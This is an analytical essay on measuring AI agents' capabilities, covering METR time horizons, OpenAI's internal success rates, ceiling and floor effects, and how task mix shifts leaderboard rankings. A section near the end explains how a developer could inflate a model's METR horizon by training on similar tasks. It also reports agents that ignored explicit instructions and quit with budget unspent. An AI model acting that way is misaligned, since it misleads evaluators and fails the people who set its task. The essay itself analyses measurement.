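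The ARC Prize Foundation has a theory that favours direct training. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it argues that reasoning models can automate a domain only if two conditions hold:

1. The model already has enough knowledge of the domain.
2. The domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct, as a program's tests do.

Meeting these conditions costs money, so the foundation expects automation to reach new areas as companies invest in them, starting with the most profitable. On this view, an occupation without that investment could remain unautomated indefinitely, however capable models became at software.

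The strict version of this theory is hard to reconcile with models' large improvement on freelance projects, where people have to judge whether a design or a report is good enough. A weaker version could still be right if developers have found usable substitutes for exact feedback, such as grading by another model.

Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by similar margins on two very different benchmarks, which is some evidence of general improvement. In log-odds, its lead was about 1.0 on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work, and about 0.9 on ARC-AGI-3, which uses abstract games (81.2% against 62.7% with the standard harness). If Anthropic had mainly trained Fable 5.2 on freelance work, its lead there should have been much larger than on ARC-AGI-3. This evidence is weak because ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as success, and Anthropic may have trained the model on both kinds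 of task.

A better test would track models' scores in an occupation that no developer had trained for. If scores rose with general capability, that would indicate transfer. If they stayed flat until someone built practice tasks, direct training would be the better explanation. GDPx's finance and law tasks would suit this test because nearly every model starts from zero, but outsiders would need to know what the developers had trained on.

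## The gap between benchmark tasks and real work

Agents can struggle with real jobs even in fields they have practised heavily, such as software, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real jobs. Benchmark designers define the goal, gather the files an agent needs and make sure a program can check the result. METR calls the features of real work that this preparation tends to remove "messiness". Kwa and colleagues scored METR's tasks on 16 of these features, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the task.

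METR's staff acknowledge that its tasks are fairly clean by this standard. In a passage that Witkin quotes, they note that programs score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgments. No task involves another autonomous agent, few limit an important resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Yusuf Rossi's exchange would be messier if a second employee were editing the same order, or if the shop could never recover a keyboard sent out by mistake.

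### Messier and cleaner tasks in 2025

Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group. Models released up to early 2025 did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, and the study found no sign that progress on the messier group was levelling off. If real work follows the same pattern, messy tasks will take longer to automate but can still be automated.

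That assumption is very uncertain, because even the messier group contained only tasks that a program could score. The comparison can't show how fast agents were improving at work that only a person can judge.

Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 but only 2 of 32 by o1. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of the GPT-4 failures and 16 of the o1 failures. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable, but the newer model was clearly better at reacting to visible errors. Agents still had trouble when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information they hadn't been given.

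### Grading by program and by people

In automatic grading, a program checks the result against fixed rules, while in whole-product grading, someone who would use the work judges whether it is good enough as it stands. A change to a program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the program's maintainers, for instance because it duplicates something already in the code. Automatic grading can also be too strict, as in the ShellBench attempts that picked the right restaurant but failed for not naming their files.

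In 2026, METR compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a real project in which volunteers compete publicly to train a small language model as fast as possible. The project's maintainer reviewed the agents' ideas. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

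Six models started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to speed up the training, but careful checks showed that their gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. A person would need about $3,750 to achieve a 1.5% gain, so an agent that spent its full $10,000 on one was poor value. METR estimated that agents and people achieve equal gains at a budget between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

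The maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. A timer alone would therefore have given the agents too much credit by counting both noise and ideas the project couldn't use. The 70% figure is one maintainer's estimate for one project, and that project is unusually easy to measure. Automatic and human judgments could well differ more where quality is harder to define.

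### Success inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents perform at a company's own work. For its first report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) used an updated method and counted tasks that agents completed without human intervention. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the gain on the longer tasks is larger in log-odds (1.28 against 1.05).

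Success varied greatly between kinds of work. The figures in the table cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The figures for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
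|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

The same pattern appears in broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

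Requiring no intervention makes this a strict test. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks included at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate by more than half. The unaided rate could understate what agents can finish alone, because a researcher might step in even when the agent isn't stuck, either because a quick hint is faster than waiting or because the goal has changed. The rate could also be too high, because work that looks complete sometimes contains mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, and a classifier may not catch them all.

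OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure capability alone. They may have learned to pick tasks that suit agents, which would raise the success rate, or started delegating harder ones, which would lower it.

The figures also don't show what share of OpenAI's research is done by agents. For Anthropic's own AI research and development, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. If people delegate only small jobs to an agent, it could succeed at nearly all of them and still lead very little of the work.

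### Naam's argument

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. Naam uses both companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research.

Naam compares 80% horizons, which are about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI, after he raises OpenAI's reported figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He then converts general capability scores into METR horizons, using the rule that the horizon doubles with every five index points. The METR horizons are roughly six hours, or 41 times the Google figure, and nine hours, or 33 times the OpenAI figure.

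Naam also argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the index rule predicted. It also fell behind the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast AI progress that now overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He concludes that the benchmark charts are misleading about how capable agents are and how quickly they are improving.

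The widening of the gap matters most for forecasts. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and the length of tasks agents can complete doubled every four months, agents would reach the predicted length on real tasks about 20 months late. A growing gap could make a forecast of when AI will automate its own development wrong by many years.

### Whose hours the figures count

Part of the gap may come from how each side measures human time. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to a task, while a researcher at an AI company already knows the code and the project. Naam acknowledges this, but says the gaps he reports are much larger than the tenfold speed advantage he allows for specialists.

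His reply is correct, but a tenfold correction would still remove most of the delay. It would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings, which would shorten the delay from 20 months to seven. Correcting for the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and maintainers would leave a 1.8- to 6.6-fold gap.

The correction is right only if OpenAI's time estimates are for its own experienced researchers. If they are for a capable outsider, both sides of the comparison already measure time for the same kind of worker, and the full gap remains. OpenAI describes the measure only as the estimated time a human would take.

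Errors in the estimates of task length also lower the 80% horizon, even if the estimates are too high as often as too low. For example, a one-hour task labelled as 15 minutes lowers the success rate on supposedly short tasks.

### Impossible requests and task selection

A few impossible requests can also shorten the 80% horizon a lot. Suppose one request in ten is impossible because its instructions contradict each other or a file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would then have to succeed on 89% of the possible ones. On a logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures, this would cut the 80% horizon to about a third of its length and the 50% horizon to about 70%.

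Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he says uncertainty about its size doesn't change his overall conclusions. Whether to make the adjustment depends on the question. Someone estimating an agent's ability should exclude requests that nobody could satisfy, but a manager planning next month's work should include them, because staff will keep making them.

Researchers also choose tasks differently from benchmark designers. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. Someone running several agents can give one of them a task it will probably fail, since failure wastes only some computing time. This would lower the success rate even if the agents were no less capable.

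The kind of work probably has a large effect too. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models, a difference of 2.4 in log-odds. If success falls with task length as steeply as OpenAI's data imply, tasks of a single kind would have to become roughly 20 to 40 times as long to cause such a drop. Some of the difference could come from length, because the monitoring tasks may have been shorter on average. Even so, one company's internal tasks may differ from each other almost as much as Naam's average company task differs from METR's.

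His claim about the size of the gap holds up fairly well against these objections. Agents clearly do much worse on delegated research than a literal reading of the benchmark horizon suggests, but the figures 33 and 41 are poor estimates of how much capability they lose outside a benchmark. The benchmark figure in the comparison is an extrapolation, and METR has warned against treating its horizons as the length of a job that an agent can do.

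### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's March and October figures are consistent with either a widening gap or a stable one, depending on the curve used. The next table extends a logistic curve to shorter tasks, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the task lengths for the two groups. These are the midpoints of each group's range on a logarithmic scale.

| Curve | 50% horizon, March → October | 80% horizon, March → October |
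|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each month | 51 minutes → 2.2 hours | 13 → 16 minutes |
| Same slope in both months | 37 minutes → 2.5 hours | 7 → 28 minutes |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon grows by only about 30% in seven months, which agrees with Naam, but with a shared slope it quadruples. METR found that a shared slope better predicts results on its own tasks, but nobody has shown that it does so for work inside OpenAI.

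The benchmark trend over the same months was close to the faster of these estimates. OpenAI's version of the capability index rose at 16.4 points a year, or 1.9 doublings in seven months under the five-point rule. The shared-slope curve gives 2.0 doublings, so by that estimate the gap hardly changed. With separate slopes, the gap at 80% success almost tripled.

Both 80% figures come from extending a curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, the shortest in the data, so neither deserves much confidence. Naam's comparison of June with October uses more of OpenAI's data, but four months is a short time to measure a trend, especially if researchers were also changing what they delegated. His claim that the gap is widening is plausible at 80% success but has much less support at 50%.

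The way people estimate task length can also change the measured growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suggest that the SWE-bench estimates, which were meant to reflect how long people who know the code would take, may have been too low for contractors, particularly on the easier repairs. OpenAI's estimates could have a similar bias, in either direction.

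Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. METR warned that the index behind this finding covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It added that the figure could instead be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

### Weeks of coding and minutes of research

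Some agents have done far better on real projects than their measured horizons suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR staff member, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), or moved a giant game to a new system. Each project would take one person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than most people had expected. The writer no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

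OpenAI's October figure of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours doesn't contradict the compiler result, because the two kinds of task are very different. A compiler has an exact specification and many programs to test it on, so an agent can keep finding its own mistakes for weeks. Many research tasks offer no such test. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) draws the same distinction in its study of agents at AI companies. The agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker when they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate an opponent.

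METR's November update found the same weakness in judgment. Any single discount used to convert benchmark hours to real hours would therefore be too large for some projects and too small for others. How easily an agent can check its progress may be a better guide to its performance than how long the job takes a person.

### Two attempts at open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested work of the second kind. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave each question to a leading AI agent. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the results in training or found them online. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers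 and firmly rejected both.

The researchers spent more than 100 hours reading the records to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Many of o1's failures on METR's tasks had also come from giving up too soon.

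AI reviewing tools identified many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. Members of the research team disagree about whether this was because the agents lacked creativity or couldn't let go of an early conclusion. The agents also ignored clear instructions about the paper's length and how long to spend exploring, failures that a program could have caught.

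Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the team are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, and they recruited collaborators with other views to limit any bias. A reader commented on the essay that the test measured a model together with its harness. Better software for tracking the budget and scheduling reviews might fix some of these failures without a stronger model.

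Kirgis and colleagues expect such weaknesses to limit how much AI can speed up research as a whole. Their reasoning uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI made 80% of research 100 times as fast, research as a whole would go only 4.8 times as fast, because the other 20% would take as long as before. Kirgis and colleagues don't claim to know how much of AI research falls into that slow share, or whether companies need open-ended research of this kind to keep improving their models.

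OpenAI's interviews with its staff suggest that agents can already help with some of it. The researchers said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. Those agents worked alongside experts who could reject their bad ideas early, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had six days to pursue theirs.

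## Ceiling and floor effects

A success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the same change in a model affects it less as it nears either end. The table shows how much the success rate changes with a gain or loss of one unit of log-odds.

| Starting success rate | After gaining one unit | After losing one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 95% | 98% | 87% |

The same improvement raises the middle model's score by 23 points but the strongest model's by only 3, so progress can seem to stall near the top when it hasn't. An equal setback lowers the middle model's score by 23 points and the weakest model's by about 1, which makes the weakest model look robust only because its score had little room to fall.

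Converting scores to log-odds corrects the scale but doesn't recover the lost precision. On a test of 100 tasks, a rise from 50% to 73% is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 95% to 98% is only 1.2 times its standard error, although the model improved about as much in log-odds.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, can appear to level off near the ceiling even when models are still improving. Lee gives scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the real maximum is around 93%, and guessing scores 25%. Rescaled so that guessing is 0% and the real maximum is 100%, the three scores are about 90%, 93% and 95%. Each gain is then about 0.4 in log-odds, the same as a rise from 50% to 60%. This correction depends heavily on the estimated error rate,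 and Lee warns that differences among recent scores could be noise.

Floor effects also hide progress, because a test on which every model scores zero can't show whether newer models are getting closer to succeeding. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

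A floor effect can also make steady improvement look sudden. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, which small language models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump.

Suppose an answer has ten parts and earns credit only if all ten are right. Four successive models get each part right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Their chances of a fully correct answer are these rates raised to the tenth power, or 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. The log-odds of a correct answer rise by about 1.5 at every step, although the last step looks much larger in percentage points. On a test with 100 such questions, the first model would probably score zero.

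Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the sudden jumps in performance became mostly smooth curves. With more test questions, even small models did better than chance.

Wei objected that partial credit can fail to measure what matters, because someone who asks for a sum needs the right number. This is true, but it doesn't contradict the explanation, because steady improvement in the parts can still make the whole answer suddenly useful.

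*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) raised a stronger objection to the view that scoring methods explain sudden abilities. It compared models by how well they predicted text during training. On some tasks, models performed no better than guessing until they predicted text well enough, even when scoring gave credit for near misses. Scoring therefore explains many sudden abilities but probably not all.

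The same distortion affects agents' scores. The best results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, rose from 0.5% to 7.8%, then to 30.2% and then to 62.7%. The first gain is the smallest in percentage points but the largest in log-odds (2.8, against 1.6 and 1.4). The conversion to log-odds is rough because the scores depend on efficiency as well as success.

### The January 2026 revision

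A time horizon has no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. METR can accurately estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if the suite has enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. By late 2025, the original suite had too few long tasks to give accurate estimates for the best models.

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the descriptions or human completion times of 53 others. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering the upper limit from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

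The narrower intervals somewhat understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if human times were exact. METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the intervals widened by 14%.

The revision also changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
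|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Only the later GPT-4's new estimate falls outside its old interval. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times the first GPT-4's on the old tasks and 91 times on the new ones, a difference of three-quarters of a doubling. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

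### Two estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

The larger suite soon had too few hard tasks as well. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours. Aigazine gives the 95% interval as 6 to nearly 98 hours. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), the result turned excitement about METR's graph into panic.

In March, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting, where a penalty on steep slopes had made each curve fall too gently. If a model passes most of the suite, a gentler curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the model's horizon is overestimated. METR found that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

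The upper limit is 5.5 times the central estimate, while the central estimate is less than 2.5 times the lower limit. The suite has plenty of tasks that show Opus 4.6 can do more than a few hours' work, but very few that show where its ability ends. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the original estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, an even larger effect than that of the correction. The drop occurred mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public AI research tasks. Leaked answers could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

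### The argument that progress had sped up

The argument that growth was accelerating predates Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons* argued from the January revision that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Opus 4.6 then had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview seemed to continue the faster growth.

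METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its graph in May, but could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. Only some of the 31 longest tasks take people that long, and none takes much more than 30 hours. Other analysts extrapolated. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours, and the forecast from Anthropic's capability index was 40 hours. The next table shows what each figure would mean if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of exactly 12 hours and Mythos came two months later.

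| Horizon for Mythos Preview | Doublings since Opus 4.6 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.4 | 4.8 months |
| 40 hours | 1.7 | 5 weeks |
| 87 hours | 2.9 | 3 weeks |

METR's graph is not good evidence of a further acceleration in early 2026, because its tasks can't distinguish between a time horizon of 16 hours and one of 87 hours for Mythos. A 16-hour horizon would put Mythos almost exactly on the trend from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, in which the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. An 87-hour horizon would mean that progress had become about seven times as fast.

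Other evidence also suggested that Mythos could complete tasks longer than 16 hours. Forecasting AI Futures notes that it completed two of Anthropic's three research tasks that would take an expert over 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to determine its time horizon, but the result makes the 16-hour figure less likely.

The case for faster growth since 2024 is stronger because it doesn't depend on these two models. Epoch AI found an acceleration in several measures, starting at about the time reasoning models arrived. It cautions that the measures favour programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically during training, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

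### Harder tasks and stricter reliability

Adding longer tasks is the most direct remedy, but each addition soon becomes too easy. If horizons double every 4.7 months, doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps the suite useful for less than five more months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR's newer suite goes well beyond 30 hours, and timing people on tasks that long is expensive. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. About half of the attempts at longer tasks in METR's original data failed, which could double the cost of each usable human time. Few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs to attempt such a task.

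In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus proposed keeping the same tasks and requiring a higher success rate. He argued that Mythos had reached the suite's ceiling only at the 50% success threshold, and that plenty of headroom remained at 80% and even more at 95%.

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was roughly 4 hours, and METR still has longer tasks for comparison. But METR points out that the 80% figure isn't an independent measurement, because the 50% and 80% horizons both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the curve can become shallower, which can lower the 80% horizon.

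At 95%, the remedy is vulnerable to faulty tasks. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6's 95% horizon would be only about five minutes, and a few faulty tasks of around that length could determine the result. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than its whole suite contained in January. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

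A related remedy is to change the scale. In a July review of capability measures, METR (2026) describes counting "nines" of reliability:

nines = −log10(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% is one nine and 99% is two. The rise from 95% to 98% adds 0.4 of a nine, while the rise from 50% to 73% adds less than 0.3. Counting nines suits users such as banks, for which halving a small failure rate may matter a great deal. But it needs just as many reliable tasks, and it makes the differences between weak models almost disappear.

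Testers can also make existing tasks harder by limiting how many tokens agents may use. METR cites the UK AI Security Institute, which capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens because their success rates without the cap were too high to calculate time horizons. But newer models may gain the most from using many tokens, so a cap could restore the differences between models while hiding much of what the best one can do.

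### Scores based on quality and cost

Pass/fail scoring hides differences between agents on the same side of the threshold. If a task requires agents to make a program at least 5% faster, agents that achieve speedups of 6% and 30% both pass, and agents that achieve 1% and 4% both fail. Scoring the size of the speedup distinguishes all four and can detect differences between models in fewer runs.

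To express such scores in human terms, METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon. Let A(x) be the improvement an agent makes with a budget of x dollars, and H(x) the improvement a person makes with the same money. The expenditure horizon is the largest x for which

A(x) ≥ H(x)

Agents tend to improve quickly at first and then level off, so they are better value than people only up to a certain budget. In METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, the result depended heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

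| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' gains level off at about 1% to 1.5%, so in the lower two rows the horizon is roughly that gain multiplied by the assumed human cost. METR says the models' ranking stays roughly the same, but GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first row. METR's preferred figure of $2,500 relies partly on interviews with two contributors, so the comparison between agents and people is much less certain than the agents' gains.

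The measure is also expensive. METR spent up to $10,000 and five days on each run, then, to remove noise, repeated the training more than 40 times for every claimed improvement. The measure has a floor too, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both score $0.

The expenditure horizon will also stop working at the top, because once an agent beats people at every budget, the two curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined. For that case, METR's review suggests dividing what a person would spend to reach a given result by what the agent spends. This ratio still works when agents always win, but only for results that both people and agents can reach.

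Fitted ability scores such as Epoch's index avoid the ceiling of any single benchmark, but they need a steady supply of tests that the best models still fail. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models. A one-point difference may also represent different amounts of ability at different points on the scale, so for models above an older benchmark's ceiling, the scores' ranking is more reliable than the distances between them.

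### Leaving out uninformative tasks

The easiest remedy is to ignore tasks that can't distinguish between the models, but the results then depend on the rule for choosing which tasks to ignore. METR's March note lists six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't always pass, with success rates of 0%, 0%, 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. On the same tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0%, 83%, 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

Excluding every task that either model always passed or always failed would leave one of the six, on which success rose from 25% to 86%. It would also remove the clearest sign of improvement, a task on which success rose from 0% to 100%.

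A looser rule would drop a task only if both models always passed it or both always failed it. That leaves five tasks and raises the average gain from 62 points to 74, though neither model has improved. Adding a third model could bring the sixth task back and shrink the gain again. The looser rule is a reasonable way to find where two models differ, but the gap it produces applies only to those models and tasks.

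## Differences in task mix

Leaving tasks out changes an average because it changes the mix of tasks. A difference in mix can even reverse a comparison between models. If users give model A mostly easy tasks and model B mostly hard ones, A can have the higher average even though B is better at both easy and hard tasks.

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of easy tasks | Overall success |
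|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 80% | 78% |
| Model B | 95% | 45% | 40% | 65% |

A's overall rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78%, and B's is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 45, or 65%. On an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, A would score 60% and B 70%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. On B's mix of tasks, A would score 54%, 11 points below B. A's easier mix adds 24 points to its score, which more than offsets that gap.

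B scores higher on any mix of tasks given to both models, because it is better at both easy and hard tasks. If A instead scored 50% on hard tasks, A would be better at hard tasks and B at easy ones. B would then score higher on any mix with more than half easy tasks, and A on any mix with less than half, so there would be no way to calculate which model was better overall.

### Close contests on leaderboards

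The models on a leaderboard usually attempt the same tasks, which rules out Simpson's paradox, but the designers' choice of tasks can still favour some models. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) rescored 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from 12 projects. The usual score counts every repair equally, but Huang counted every project equally, which moved scores by up to 12 points. One submission using Claude Opus 4.5 had led another using Doubao-Seed-Code 79.2% to 78.8%, but after reweighting it trailed 76.8% to 78.0%.

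That reversal could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval around each reweighted score was about 15 points wide, roughly twice what 500 equally weighted repairs would give. Huang accepted a lead only if it was at least two points and its interval excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten submissions, 39 failed this rule, five passed, and one depended on the task mix. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Huang found no clear lead.

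Changing the task mix is much less likely to reverse the order of two models when the gap between them is large. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compared rankings from full benchmarks with rankings from the questions that least favoured particular model families. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between families reversed. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built many 1,000-question tests with different mixes of subjects and found that the top-ranked model could change even when the broad order of the models did not. The mix therefore matters more to a buyer choosing between two leading models than to one comparing a leading model with a weak one.

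Huang also calculates how far the mix must shift before a lead disappears. Suppose one model leads another by 10 points on web tasks and trails by 6 on spreadsheets, and 60% of the tasks are web tasks. The first model leads by 3.6 points overall, and its lead disappears when the web share falls to 37.5%. A buyer with only a quarter of their work on the web would do better with the other model.

### Fourteen tasks

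METR's time horizon adjusts for task length, because its curve estimates success at each length, but it doesn't adjust for topic. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and that METR's data then included only 14 tasks in that range.

With so few tasks, a single result can noticeably change the estimated horizon. If a model passed 8 of the 14 instead of 7, its log-odds of success on them would rise by 0.29. At the slope METR estimated for GPT-5, that increase corresponds to a horizon about 40% longer. The actual change would be smaller because METR also fits its curve to the shorter and longer tasks.

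Many of the tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work, and METR had published descriptions of the collection they came from. A developer could train a model on similar tasks written by contractors or generated by another model. The trained model's horizon would then grow as if it had become better at long tasks in general. This could happen unintentionally, since AI companies have commercial reasons to train on cybersecurity and machine learning.

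A model can also look worse when tasks are concentrated in a few topics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post's writer suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training in cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, the model's 59-minute horizon partly reflected a weakness in that subject, not only a limit on task length.

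METR staff accepted part of the criticism. One replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks was one of the main reasons people read too much into the graph. METR's January note said it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two, which could favour the kinds of work at which models are about to improve. It also said it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

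METR still defends the long-run trend, arguing that horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, so modest errors hardly change the slope. A staff member also replaced the logistic curve with a cruder one and still found exponential growth. These replies are convincing about the trend since 2019, but they don't support conclusions about 2025 alone or about which of that year's models was best. METR has since added many long tasks, so each one affects the results less, but the suite still covers mainly the same few subjects.

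### Epoch's test for acceleration

Topics matter even more when progress is faster in some than in others. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML V2. It fitted eight trends to each measure, from a straight line to curves that steepen over time. It then fitted each trend only to earlier models and checked how well it predicted the next six months of results.

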